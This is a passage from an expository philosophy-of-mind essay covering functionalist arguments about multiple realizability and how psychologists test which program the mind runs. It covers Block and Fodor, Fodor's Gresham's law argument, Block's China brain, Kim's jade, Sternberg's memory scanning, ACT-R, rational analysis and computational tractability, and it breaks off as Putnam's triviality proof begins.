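Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave three reasons to think that different hardware can support the same mental state. First, the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley had argued that many different brain structures can serve the same psychological function. Block and Fodor admitted that others might dispute how general this was, but pointed to right-handed people who develop language in the right half of the brain after an early injury. Second, unrelated species facing the same problem might evolve similar psychology with different physiology. Third, for any match between mental and physical states in an organism, it seemed possible to build a machine with similar psychology in which the match failed.

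These grounds differ greatly in strength. The injured patients were real, but both their hemispheres were made of human neurons, and a critic could ask whether the difference between left and right is relevant. The point about evolution was a conjecture. Block and Fodor wrote that there was "no particular reason" to expect the physiology of pain to be alike in distant species, which is weaker than finding that it differs. The machine was hypothetical, and a brain-state theorist would deny that it had the mental state, which is the point in dispute.

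Block and Fodor then stated functionalism more precisely than Putnam had. In their version, every organism with a mind has a "unique best description" as an automaton, and each type of psychological state corresponds to exactly one state in the automaton's table. They needed the word "best" because some descriptions fit too easily. Everything a dead organism ever did makes up a finite list, so some Turing machine can reproduce it. Everything also fits the description of a "null" Turing machine, which has one state and stays in it.

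The precise version is specific enough to be refuted, and Block and Fodor argued that it is false. If you say "damn" when you stub your toe and someone else says "darn", the theory implies that the two of you have different types of pain, because automata are in the same state only if the same inputs would lead to the same outputs and next states.

The problem gets worse because a difference in one state can make other states different too. Suppose two clerks both run the parity checker with a coin. When the coin shows tails and no bell rings, one calls "odd" and the other calls "still odd", so their Odd states are different. Their Even states are then different too, since a bell takes one clerk from Even to the first kind of Odd and the other to the second kind. The clerks therefore have no states in common. By the same reasoning, two people whose tables differed at any point would share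 no mental states, provided each could get from any state to any other.

Other everyday facts made it hard to equate mental states with the states of an automaton. An automaton is in one state at a time, but a person can think about lunch while feeling cold. Its table lists a finite number of states, but apart from limits of memory and lifespan, there is no end to the things a person could believe, such as 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and so on.

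Functionalists could retreat to the claim that each mental state corresponds to some more abstract property of the table. Block and Fodor gave a deliberately far-fetched example, in which an organism believes that the sun is 93,000,000 miles away if and only if the first n columns of its table contain only odd numbers. Their arguments did not rule out this kind of theory, but they called it "very much weaker". It is also much harder to test. Block and Fodor could object to the precise version only because it specified exactly which states had to match, and critics cannot raise comparable objections to the weaker version until someone names the abstract property.

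### Fodor's argument from money

Jerry Fodor drew a wider conclusion about science. If the same mental state can occur in very different hardware, he argued, then nobody should expect to derive the laws of psychology from the laws of physics, even if every mental event is a physical event. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, set out what a derivation would require. Suppose a science such as economics or psychology has a law that *S*₁ situations bring about *S*₂ situations. To reduce it, a physicist needs two physical kinds, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and the following laws:

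- Law to reduce: *S*₁*x* → *S*₂*x*
- Bridge laws: *S*₁*x* ⇄ *P*₁*x* and *S*₂*x* ⇄ *P*₂*x*
- Law of physics: *P*₁*x* → *P*₂*x*

The single arrow means "brings about". The double arrow connects each kind in the higher science with one physical kind.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. It is about monetary exchanges, and those can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a check. No interesting physical property is common to all of them. The best bridge a physicist could write would be a long disjunction, a statement joined by "or" (which logicians write as ∨):

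*Sx* ⇄ *P*₁*x* ∨ *P*₂*x* ∨ … ∨ *P*ₙ*x*

In words, something is a monetary exchange if and only if it consists of handing over wampum, or handing over dollar bills, or signing a check, and so on. For pain, the list might include a human brain state, an octopus brain state and a state of some robot. Fodor allowed that such a statement could be true but denied that it could be a law, because a law would have to cover every possible monetary exchange, not just the ones that actually occur.

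Fodor argued that even if each item on the list brings about its effect by law, the whole list need not, because joining two laws with "or" doesn't produce a third. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. But it isn't a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

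Fodor called reduction an empirical question and didn't think he had proved it impossible. His evidence about the brain was mostly negative. He wrote in 1974 that there were "no firm data for any but the grossest correspondence" between psychological and neurological types. He also relied on the possibility that automata would one day satisfy the laws of psychology.

Fodor expected the laws of psychology to have exceptions that a more basic science would explain. For instance, if a relay's contact sticks in cold weather, the relay gives the wrong answer, and an engineer can explain why by talking about metal, which the parity checker's table doesn't mention. Allowing such exceptions is reasonable, but it lets a theorist blame any failed prediction on the hardware, and the only way to check is to examine the particular hardware that failed. Psychologists would therefore need to know about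 neurons to tell an exception from a refutation, even if they could state their laws without mentioning them.

### Could an alchemist have said the same?

In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland's paper *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* attacked the everyday theory that people act on beliefs and desires. Churchland thought this theory was probably false and that neuroscience might replace it. Functionalists could answer that beliefs and desires are functional states, so it doesn't matter if neuroscientists never find anything in the brain that matches them. Churchland argued that functionalism would have protected alchemy in the same way.

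Churchland imagined an alchemist using the same defense. Alchemists explained the behavior of metals by immaterial spirits, one of which they called mercury. When chemists found no such spirits, an alchemist could have replied that being "ensouled by mercury" was a functional state all along. Matter is in this state if it tends to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other matter in the same state. The new chemistry of elements would then describe only the hardware, so its failure to mention spirits would be no objection to alchemy.

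Functionalists can find a reply in Fodor's paper, written seven years earlier. Fodor argued that monetary exchanges are worth grouping together because true generalizations apply to them, including generalizations about what would happen in cases that never arise. He didn't claim that any set of descriptions makes a science. Alchemists predicted that they could turn lead into gold, and calling the spirits in their theory functional states doesn't change the fact that they couldn't.

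The reply works against alchemy, but it doesn't fully answer Churchland's worry. Since Fodor let the higher sciences have exceptions, the alchemist could call every failed batch of gold an exception. To prevent this, we have to require that exceptions be exceptions to a law that otherwise holds, and that the alchemist explain what was wrong with each piece of lead. An alchemist who has no successes and can't explain the failures has no law. Psychologists are better off as long as their laws make successful predictions about some kind of hardware. If a psychologist brings up functional roles only after the predictions have failed, Churchland's comparison is fair.

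### A nation acting as a brain

Churchland thought functionalism protected bad theories. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block objected that it also attributed minds to things that don't have them, a fault he called "liberalism". Functionalists had accused brain-state theorists of the opposite fault, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls "chauvinism", because those theorists seemed to deny sensations and beliefs to any creature whose brain was unlike a human one. Block argued that the troubles functionalists found in other theories affected their own as well.

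Block's best-known example used the population of China, which he chose because it had about a billion people. Each person gets a two-way radio connected to the others and to an artificial body, and carries out one small part of the table that describes a human mind. Satellites display the system's current state to everyone. For an hour, the body behaves as a person would. If running the right table is enough for a mind, the nation as a whole has one and can be in pain, in addition to whatever its citizens feel, which Block found very hard to believe.

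Putnam had included his third clause so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as feeling pain. The clause also excludes the nation, because the nation's parts are people who can feel pain themselves. Piccinini calls the clause ad hoc.

Block's counterexample to Putnam's clause involves tiny creatures who fly tiny spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A traveler spends years in their part of the universe, eating food made of these ships, until the ships have replaced all the matter in the traveler's body. The traveler's brain chemistry stays the same, but Putnam's clause implies that the traveler can no longer feel pain.

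The clause also conflicts with the reason for leaving out the hardware. Putnam would say that two systems running the same table could differ in whether they felt pain, depending on what their parts were like. Anyone who keeps the clause gives up the universality assumption, at least for hardware made of people.

Many functionalists would rather accept that the nation has a mind. They reply that the example only seems absurd, and that someone who had never heard of brains would find it just as hard to believe that a lump of nerve cells, none of which understands anything, could have a mind. Block had anticipated this reply. He argued that people know brains can support minds because they have both themselves, and that nobody has a similar reason to believe a nation can.

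That is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't provide a test. The nation behaves like a person because Block designed it to, so its behavior can't count against functionalism. The objection rests only on the conviction that the nation feels nothing, and watching the artificial body can't prove a functionalist wrong who doesn't share that conviction. Block and Fodor had noticed the difficulty in 1972. If a state could play the whole role of pain without any feeling, functionalists would have to say that an organism could be in pain while feeling nothing, which Block and Fodor found "totally unacceptable". They didn't say how anyone could find out whether such a state was possible.

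### Kim's jade and Fodor's answer

The last of these objections is about evidence. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim asked how observations of one kind of hardware could support a law about very different kinds. His example was jade, which is two minerals that people once took to be one. The two, jadeite and nephrite, look alike but have different chemical compositions.

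Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, but every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but hardly any about nephrite, the other mineral called jade, so "All jade is green" is poorly supported. Kim thought this was because jade isn't the kind of thing that laws are about, since it is just jadeite or nephrite.

Kim argued that pain is in the same position if its hardware varies as functionalists claim. One possible law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Psychologists have tested it on people, and perhaps on a few other mammals. If pain in a Martian is a completely different physical state, with different causes and effects, then human results are no more evidence about Martians than tests on jadeite are about nephrite. So the more varied functionalists say the hardware is, the less reason they have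 to expect one psychology to cover it all.

His alternative resembled Lewis's. Kim recommended "local reductions", with a separate bridge law for each kind of structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a law pairs a mental state *M* with a physical state *P*, but only in things that have a certain structure *N*:

For every *x* with structure *N*: *Mx* ⇄ *Px*

Human psychology would then be about human brains, and octopus psychology about octopus brains. Each law would name the hardware it applied to.

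Fodor's 1997 reply, subtitled "Still Autonomous After All These Years", was a sequel to his 1974 paper. He agreed with Kim about jade but denied that pain is like it. Being jade is nothing more than being jadeite or nephrite, so the list is closed and there is no further property for a law to be about. The list of things that could play the role of pain is open, and anything that plays the role belongs on it. Fodor thought scientists had to find out whether there are laws about everything in that role, and that Kim couldn't settle the question in advance by pointing out that the hardware varies. Mountains are made of all sorts of rock, but geologists still make useful generalizations about them. Fodor admitted that he had no idea why such different materials should produce such stable patterns.

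He was right that variety alone doesn't rule out a law, as the parity checker shows. A relay, a water valve and a clerk have nothing interesting in common physically, but each will output "odd" after 41 signals. But this generalization needs no evidence, because it follows from the table, and anything that broke it wouldn't have been running the table. Evidence matters for generalizations that the table leaves open, such as how often the checker makes mistakes late in the afternoon. The clerk probably makes more of them then, but we can't conclude anything about the valve from that.

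The law about pain and anxiety could be of either sort. If causing anxiety is part of the role that defines pain, then the law holds for every kind of hardware, but only because a state that didn't cause anxiety wouldn't count as pain. If it isn't part of the role, Kim's question still needs an answer, and it is harder to answer because the list of possible hardware is open-ended. Results from the first few kinds are weak evidence about the rest unless there is some reason why the rest should be similar.

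People and octopuses both had ancestors that needed to avoid injury, so natural selection may have given them similar reactions to pain by different physical means. That would justify some confidence that results from humans also hold for octopuses, but not for beer cans, which have no such history.

Fodor's answer therefore rebuts the claim that there can't be laws about minds in general, but it isn't evidence for any particular law. A psychologist who thinks that random shocks make every creature in pain anxious would learn more from studying one octopus well than from studying another thousand people. Kim's objection leaves such a law open to refutation, since the octopus might stay calm. But to collect the evidence, the psychologist has to decide which creatures the law covers and then examine different kinds of them.

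## Psychologists ask which program the mind runs (1966–2012)

Experimental psychologists mostly study people, so they rarely have to consider minds that run on other hardware. But even for a single species, it is hard to find out which program the mind runs when they can observe only people's answers and how long they take. From the late 1960s on, psychologists repeatedly found that very different programs could fit the same measurements.

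### Thirty-eight milliseconds per digit

One of the longest disputes began with a simple memory test. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, asked students to memorize a list of one to six digits, each shown for 1.2 seconds. A warning signal followed two seconds later, and then a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the digit was on the list and another if it wasn't. They were wrong in only 1.3 percent of trials, so Sternberg could ignore their mistakes and study their response times.

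Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds. The averages for eight students fell almost exactly on a straight line, where *s* is the number of digits on the list:

response time ≈ 397 + 38*s* milliseconds

A student therefore took about 435 milliseconds with one digit in memory and about 625 with six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list for many trials in a row, and response time again rose by 38 milliseconds per digit.

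Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the digits in memory one at a time, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. Steps that don't depend on the list's length, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever, take the other 397 milliseconds.

Sternberg also thought that people always go through the whole list. If they stopped as soon as they found a match, finding a digit on a six-digit list would take 3.5 comparisons on average, and ruling out a digit that wasn't on it would take six. The line for "yes" answers would then be half as steep as the line for "no" answers, but the two slopes were about the same. He suggested that people might keep going after a match because checking whether one has occurred is slow, so it would be quicker to check once at the end than after each comparison.

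Sternberg considered whether people compare all the digits at once. If every comparison took the same time, the length of the list wouldn't matter. If the times varied, longer lists would take longer because the person has to wait for the slowest comparison, but this effect would level off as the list grew. Sternberg calculated the largest increase it could produce, and the response times he measured rose more steeply than that. This ruled out simultaneous comparisons that run independently, but not ones that slow one another down.

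### How a parallel process can imitate a serial one

A serial process handles one item after another, and a parallel process handles several at the same time. Soon after Sternberg's paper, several researchers noticed that parallel models could also produce a straight line, as Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. In the early 1970s Townsend showed that each type of model could mimic the effect of list length produced by the other. He and Dirk Vorberg then proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent.

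Suppose a person compares the test digit with two items, A and B, at the same time. Each comparison has an exponential finishing time with rate *v*, so an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has been running. If *v* is 10 per second, one comparison takes 100 milliseconds on average.

While both comparisons are running, either one might finish, so the first finish comes at a rate of 2*v*, or after 50 milliseconds on average. The time already spent on the other comparison doesn't shorten its expected remaining time, so it needs another 100 milliseconds on average. The mean total is 150 milliseconds.

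A serial process could toss a coin to decide whether to start with A or B. It would work on the first item alone at a rate of 2*v*, or 20 per second, and then on the other at a rate of *v*, or 10 per second. The mean times are 50 and 100 milliseconds, so the mean total is again 150 milliseconds.

The match isn't limited to averages. Suppose A finishes at time *a* and B finishes later, at time *b*. The probability densities for this outcome are:

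- Parallel: *v*e^(−*va*) × *v*e^(−*vb*) = *v*²e^(−*v*(*a*+*b*))
- Serial: ½ × 2*v*e^(−2*va*) × *v*e^(−*v*(*b*−*a*)) = *v*²e^(−*v*(*a*+*b*))

The ½ comes from the coin toss, and the same calculation works if B finishes first. Even an investigator who knew exactly when each comparison ended, over thousands of trials, couldn't tell the two processes apart. Knowing when each comparison began would help, but nobody can learn that from the lever.

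With these fixed rates, a third item would add only 33 milliseconds and a fourth only 25, so this parallel process doesn't fit Sternberg's straight line. A slightly different one fits if the comparisons share a limited resource, so that each runs at a rate of *u*/*k* when *k* of them are unfinished. The average wait for the next comparison to finish is then always 1/*u*, so a list of *s* digits takes *s*/*u* on average. Setting *u* at about 26 per second gives 38 milliseconds per digit.

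Townsend complained that many psychologists kept treating a straight line as proof of serial processing. He thought the line showed only that capacity is limited, which could be true of a serial or a parallel process, and he recommended experiments that slow down particular comparisons.

For example, suppose an experimenter can add 50 milliseconds to the comparison with A, the comparison with B, or both. If people make the comparisons one after the other, delaying both adds 100 milliseconds to the total time. If people make them at the same time and both take equally long, delaying both adds only 50, because the delays overlap. When the times vary from trial to trial, the delays overlap less, but together they still add less than the sum of their separate effects. The test assumes that each delay affects only the intended comparison.

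Experimenters eventually tried this on a version of Sternberg's task with two nonsense words in memory. They slowed a comparison by making one of those words sound like the test word. Of the five participants, one seemed to make the comparisons serially throughout and another in parallel throughout. The other three seemed to make them serially when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list, and in parallel when it came after 2 seconds. If the experimenters had averaged the five participants' results, they would have concluded that people search serially.

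Five people are too few to establish how common each pattern is. But the results suggest that Townsend's equivalence limited only one kind of experiment, much as two of Moore's sealed boxes can behave alike in one test and differently in another. They also suggest that the question of which program people run may have no single answer, even when the hardware is always a human brain.

### Pictures or propositions?

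Psychologists also disagreed about what the mind's programs work on. Some thought that when people imagine a chessboard, their minds hold something like a picture, with parts laid out in space. Others thought the mind holds propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king".

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that neither side could win by studying behavior. He had favored propositions, but he built a deliberately crude picture theory, in which arrays of colored dots were linked to strings of words, and defended it against the usual objections. For instance, critics said that people can call up an image directly from a description such as "my living room", whereas someone with a pile of pictures would have to search through it. Anderson replied that the pictures could have verbal labels.

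He thought both sides had made the same mistake. A claim about how the mind represents something has no consequences for behavior until a theorist specifies the processes that use the representation, and the theorist can adjust those processes to fit the data.

In symbols, suppose the picture theory has three stages. *E* encodes what the person sees as a mental picture, *T* changes the picture, for example by rotating it, and *R* turns the result into a response. The person's behavior is *R*∘*T*∘*E*, where the stage on the right comes first. Let *f* be a function that translates every picture into a set of propositions, and let *f*⁻¹ translate it back. To get a propositional theory, make three replacements:

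- *E* becomes *f*∘*E*
- *T* becomes *f*∘*T*∘*f*⁻¹
- *R* becomes *R*∘*f*⁻¹

Wherever *f*⁻¹ meets *f*, the two cancel out:

(*R*∘*f*⁻¹)∘(*f*∘*T*∘*f*⁻¹)∘(*f*∘*E*) = *R*∘*T*∘*E*

The two theories therefore predict the same behavior. If the picture theory has many processes, the same replacement works for each of them.

Suppose, for example, that one theory is that people store numbers in decimal form and multiply by ten by writing a zero at the end, so that 6 becomes 60. A rival theory is that they store numbers in binary, where 6 is 110 and 60 is 111100. Under the rival theory, people could multiply by ten by translating 110 into 6, writing a zero at the end, and translating 60 into 111100, so the two theories would always predict the same answers.

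Timing would not settle the matter, because the formula specifies only the result of the new process. Translating back and forth takes longer than adding a zero, but the binary theorist can assume that the mind gets from 110 to 111100 in a single step, as quickly as the decimal theorist's mind adds a zero.

Anderson allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice. But he thought it impossible to establish whether the mind uses pictures or propositions "barring decisive physiological data", which would be evidence about the hardware.

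Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. The reply, which *Psychological Review* printed in 1979, listed five fallacies. One was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the two theories. No such function exists if one theory's states leave out details that the other's include, and the cancellation then fails. For example, a picture of a triangle has to show a particular shape, while the proposition "there is a triangle" covers all of them.

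Anderson could avoid this objection by writing propositions detailed enough to describe every dot. His propositional theory would then copy the picture theory exactly, but it would have little to do with what supporters of propositions believed. Hayes-Roth's point is therefore a good defense of the theories psychologists actually held, though it doesn't prevent someone from inventing an imitation.

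### Pylyshyn's functional architecture

Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of mental pictures, also replied to Anderson in 1979. He thought psychologists should look for a program that uses the same steps as the mind, not just one that gives the right answers. Two systems are weakly equivalent if their inputs and outputs match, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same steps.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* points out that when two programs produce the same behavior, only indirect evidence about the states between input and output can favor one over the other. Pylyshyn thought the main evidence of this kind concerned relative complexity. If a program needs more steps for one problem than for another, people who run it should take longer to solve the first.

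In *Computation and Cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn argued that what counts as a step depends on the functional architecture, the fixed basic operations, memory and timing on which a mind's programs run. The binary theorist's single step from 110 to 111100 is a claim about this architecture. If the theorist has to use the same architecture to explain everything else people do with numbers, the claim has consequences for those tasks too. People should find multiplying by ten as easy as the decimal theory predicts, but they should also find it easy to tell whether a number is a power of two.

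Pylyshyn illustrated the importance of architecture with two ways of looking up a word. A Turing machine has to move along its tape, so the search takes longer when the tape holds more words. A computer with random-access memory can calculate a word's location from the word itself, so the number of stored words hardly matters. No program for a Turing machine can be strongly equivalent to the second method, because a Turing machine has no operation for jumping to a calculated location. If people could jump this way, Sternberg's students could have answered as quickly with six digits in memory as with one.

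Pylyshyn also proposed a way to study the architecture without examining the brain. He called an operation "cognitively penetrable" if people's beliefs and goals can alter it in a way that makes sense given what they believe or want. A penetrable operation can't be part of the fixed architecture, because some program that uses beliefs must be carrying it out. But two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Belief doesn't change that part of vision, so it might belong to the fixed architecture.

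The test threatened a well-known argument for mental pictures. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and two colleagues had people memorize a map of an invented island and then shift their attention from one landmark to another in their mental image. People took longer when the landmarks were farther apart, as if they were scanning a real map. Pylyshyn suspected that they were imitating real scanning, which they knew takes longer over greater distances. He reported that the effect disappeared when people used the same kind of map for other tasks, such as giving the compass direction from one landmark to another. If distance slows people down only when they think the task involves traveling, the slowdown probably doesn't come from the way the brain stores images.

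The test is better at ruling operations out than at confirming them. An operation that stays the same under every belief an experimenter tries might still change under some other belief, or it might be a habit that has become automatic with practice.

A functional architecture specifies what the hardware can do in one step but not what it is made of, so a silicon machine could have the same architecture as a brain. A laptop could also imitate that architecture in software, with the right number of steps but at a different speed. Pylyshyn could therefore accept multiple realizability and still have theories that experiments could refute. But he couldn't let the program run on just any machine, because the same program written for a different architecture might take different steps.

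### Soar, ACT-R and the problem of doing too much

A cognitive architecture, as modelers use the term, is an attempt to specify all of the mind's fixed machinery as a working computer system. Two of the best known are Soar, which Allen Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and ACT-R, which grew out of Anderson's work. Both use productions, rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". To explain how people subtract, for example, a modeler adds the relevant rules and facts to the architecture and runs it.

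The architectures differ in ways that matter for testing. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) notes that ACT-R applies one production at a time, whereas Soar does some things in parallel and others serially. Soar also had only one way of learning, called chunking, while ACT-R had several. Soar's developers therefore took a bigger risk, because any kind of human learning that didn't fit chunking would count against their theory.

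Varma explains that cognitive scientists prefer an architecture to an ordinary programming language because it gives them less freedom in building models. Critics thought architectures still allowed too much freedom. Schultheis, in *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures*, tested this by building a universal Turing machine inside ACT-R. Facts in ACT-R's memory served as the squares of the tape, each recording a symbol and its left and right neighbors. Schultheis wrote four productions for each of the 24 combinations of the machine's four states and six symbols. He then built a different universal machine that uses only two counters and three instructions.

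ACT-R can therefore compute anything that any computer can, in more than one way. Schultheis thought this made its successes less impressive. Suppose people are slower in condition A than in condition B, and a modeler reproduces this in ACT-R. If the modeler could just as easily have produced the opposite result, which no human shows, then we learn little about the architecture from the match.

But universality can't be the whole problem, because people with pencil and paper can also carry out any program. Newell had even argued that anything with human-level intelligence has to be universal. Schultheis replied that ACT-R should be universal in the way people are, at human speeds, but that it can instead compute the same thing by different machines in very different times.

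ACT-R does have a speed limit, because a production normally takes 50 milliseconds. A Turing machine that uses four productions per move will take at least a fifth of a second per move, so showing that ACT-R can run every program doesn't show that it can run every program quickly. But a modeler could get around this limit. Schultheis's counter machine used commands that let a production call ordinary programming code to add one to a number, and a modeler could put a whole calculation into such a call, which ACT-R would finish in a single step. Most modelers would consider this cheating. Schultheis replied that if the architecture is the theory, the architecture should rule this out, rather than relying on modelers to avoid it.

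### Newell's limit of about a hundred steps

Newell looked to the brain for a limit that modelers couldn't set for themselves. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he arranged human activity by how long it takes, with each level roughly ten times slower than the one below:

| Approximate time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | a neuron acts |
| 10 milliseconds | a small circuit of neurons acts |
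| 100 milliseconds | a person makes the simplest deliberate choice |
| 1 second | a person carries out a simple operation |
| 10 seconds | a person completes a small task, such as choosing a chess move |

People show recognizably intelligent behavior within about a second. If a neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds per step, a program has time for only about a hundred circuit steps in a row. Many circuits can work at once, so the total number of operations can be much larger. But a theory on which people understand a short sentence by taking 10,000 circuit steps in a row is wrong, because that would take 100 seconds.

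The same arithmetic applies to Sternberg's experiment. If his serial interpretation is right, each comparison takes 38 milliseconds, which is enough time for about four circuit steps. A theory of memory search that needs fifty steps per digit would then be too slow for the brain, however well its answers match people's.

Newell knew that these limits could be off by a factor of two or three, but they still rule out many programs, and a modeler can't escape them by adjusting a parameter. They apply only because Newell specified the hardware. A computer made of beer cans could take 10,000 steps to understand a sentence, however long that took. Chris Eliasmith later used timing in a case against multiple realizability.

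Wells makes a similar point about materials in *The External Tape Hypothesis*. Steel, diamonds and lasers can open cans, but rice pudding is too soft. Wells points out that Turing never claimed that every material could support a mind. Knowing what a material can't do therefore helps narrow down which programs it might be running.

### Should an architecture survive its failures?

Newell didn't think psychologists should discard an architecture after one wrong prediction. He compared theories to graduate students. Once a department has admitted them, it does better to help them improve than to look for reasons to expel them. He preferred the account of science that the philosopher Imre Lakatos had developed in response to Popper.

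Lakatos thought that scientists work within long-running research programs. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. Such a program can be good science even though no single experiment refutes its core. As Schultheis explains, revisions count as progress if they let the program account for more. If they only accommodate the failed predictions, the program is pseudoscience by Lakatos's standard.

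Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, used this account to defend architectures against the charge that they can't be falsified. He found that Newell had followed Lakatos only loosely in developing Soar, but argued that architectures could still develop scientifically if researchers followed Lakatos's principles more closely. They would need a "negative heuristic", which marks the core assumptions they won't revise, and a "positive heuristic", which guides what they develop next. Others could then judge the research program by how much these heuristics help it explain.

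ACT-R's hard core includes the distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things, which Anderson adopted in 1976 and never dropped. Its protective belt includes the formulas for choosing which production to apply. Schultheis counted about 50 adjustable parameters and found general advice for setting only a few.

Cooper's defense is reasonable, but it only protects a research program that can show it is making progress. Schultheis reviewed 35 papers from 2007 and 2008 that presented ACT-R models and found that 17 had made considerable changes to the protective belt. When a new version of ACT-R came out, researchers rarely rebuilt their older models to see whether they still worked. ACT-R may well have been making progress, but without those checks nobody could tell whether the latest version explained more than its predecessors or only different things.

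### Starting from the problem the mind has to solve

If many programs produce the same behavior, a psychologist can try to predict the behavior without choosing a program. Anderson took this approach in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) and called it rational analysis. The psychologist states what a mental ability is for, describes the environment where people use it, makes as few assumptions as possible about the mind's limits, and works out the best behavior. If people behave differently, the psychologist revises the description and tries again. Varma quotes Anderson's view that "a rational analysis can stand on its own", without a theory of the architecture.

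Memory was one of the best examples. A good memory would make things easiest to recall when a person is most likely to need them. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how often words came up in *New York Times* headlines. The longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear that day, and the curve had much the same shape as the curve of human forgetting. The prediction that the curves would match doesn't involve any claims about neurons. It could have failed, because the two curves come from separate sources and could have had different shapes.

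Many later rational analyses used Bayes's rule, which specifies how to combine what a person already expects (the prior) with new evidence. In "Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience" (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that theorists could choose the prior and much else after seeing the results. They also argued that simpler theories that did not assume the mind is rational often fitted the same data equally well.

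It is easy to see how a prior could become an escape route. Suppose people watch a coin land on heads 8 times in 10 tosses and then estimate how often it will do so in the future. If they started out as if they had already seen *a* heads and *a* tails, Bayes's rule gives this estimate:

(8 + *a*) / (10 + 2*a*)

An estimate of 70 percent fits if *a* is 2.5, and 60 percent fits if *a* is 10. A theorist who chooses *a* after seeing the estimates can claim that anyone who answers between 50 and 80 percent is rational.

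Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied the same year. They distinguished the Bayesian framework from the particular models built with it. Experiments can refute a model but not the framework, which they thought researchers should judge by its usefulness. They also denied that Bayesians generally believe people are optimal. On their account, the models usually describe the problem the mind solves, and a good approximate method might solve it well enough.

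Both sides were partly right. A theorist who uses the first estimate of 70 percent to set *a* at 2.5 has to predict an estimate of 74 percent when the same people see 16 heads in 20 tosses, and that prediction could be wrong. Fixing the prior in advance therefore makes the theory testable, just as fixing the mapping between a program and a brain does. But a theorist who picks a new prior for each experiment is open to Bowers and Davis's objection, and calling Bayes's rule a framework doesn't answer it.

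A successful rational analysis does not show which program the mind runs. Two people could both estimate 74 percent, one by something like Bayes's rule and the other by a rule of thumb. To find out who used which method, a psychologist has to go back to counting steps.

### Problems that are too hard for any hardware

A theory can also fail because no machine could do what it requires in a reasonable time. Iris van Rooij argued in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that psychologists should propose only tractable functions, which a mind with realistic resources could compute.

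According to one theory, people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent combination of beliefs. Some pairs of beliefs support each other and some conflict, and the person accepts or rejects each belief so as to respect as many of these relations as possible. With 60 beliefs there are 2^60 combinations, or about a billion billion. Checking a thousand per second would take more than 30 million years. There are faster methods, but computer scientists know of none that stays fast in every case as the number of beliefs grows.

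Van Rooij pointed out that many such problems become tractable if some feature of the situation stays small. If only three pairs of beliefs conflict, for example, there are at most 64 ways to settle the beliefs in those pairs, and for each of them a standard method quickly settles the rest. A psychologist could then propose that people look for coherence only when they have few conflicts, and test whether people start to fail as the number of conflicts grows.

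This constraint applies whether the hardware is neurons, silicon or beer cans. Ordinary computers can simulate one another with only a moderate slowdown, so if the number of steps grows unmanageably fast on one, it does on the others too. Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems. Intractability can therefore count against a theory even when the theorist insists that the hardware doesn't matter.

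The mathematics behind it is less certain than it may seem. Most claims that a problem is intractable assume that P and NP are different, which means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Some more precise results rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which a certain logic problem, 3-SAT, needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as *The New York Times* reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026), so those results lost that support. P versus NP remains open. A method that beats exponential time can also still be slow. For a problem of size 10,000, a method that takes 2^√*n* steps needs 2^100, more than any brain or computer could manage.

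A theorist might reply that the brain takes shortcuts and usually finds a fairly coherent set of beliefs without searching for the best one. Van Rooij answered that the theory should then describe what the shortcut computes, since that is what people are doing.

Another reply is that people never face large cases. Ten beliefs have only 1,024 combinations, and a brain might well check them all. This reply would save the coherence theory, but only by adding a claim about how many beliefs people weigh at once. Psychologists can test that claim by giving people more than ten beliefs to weigh.

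## Putnam's and Searle's claim that everything runs every program, and the replies (from 1988)

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Two decades earlier, he had proposed that mental states are computational states. Now he was attacking an assumption shared by psychologists who disagreed about which program the mind runs, that a brain runs some programs and not others.

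This was a triviality argument, an argument that systems implement computations so easily that we learn almost nothing from being told that a system computes something. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990. If Putnam and Searle were right, naming the hardware wouldn't make a computational theory testable, because any hardware would run the program.

### Putnam's proof

The proof covers "open" systems, which light, gravity and other outside influences can reach. That includes practically everything. Putnam made two assumptions:

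- Noncyclical behavior: the system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason was that signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and leave it slightly different at each moment.
- Continuity: electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary smoothly from place to place, except perhaps at scattered points.

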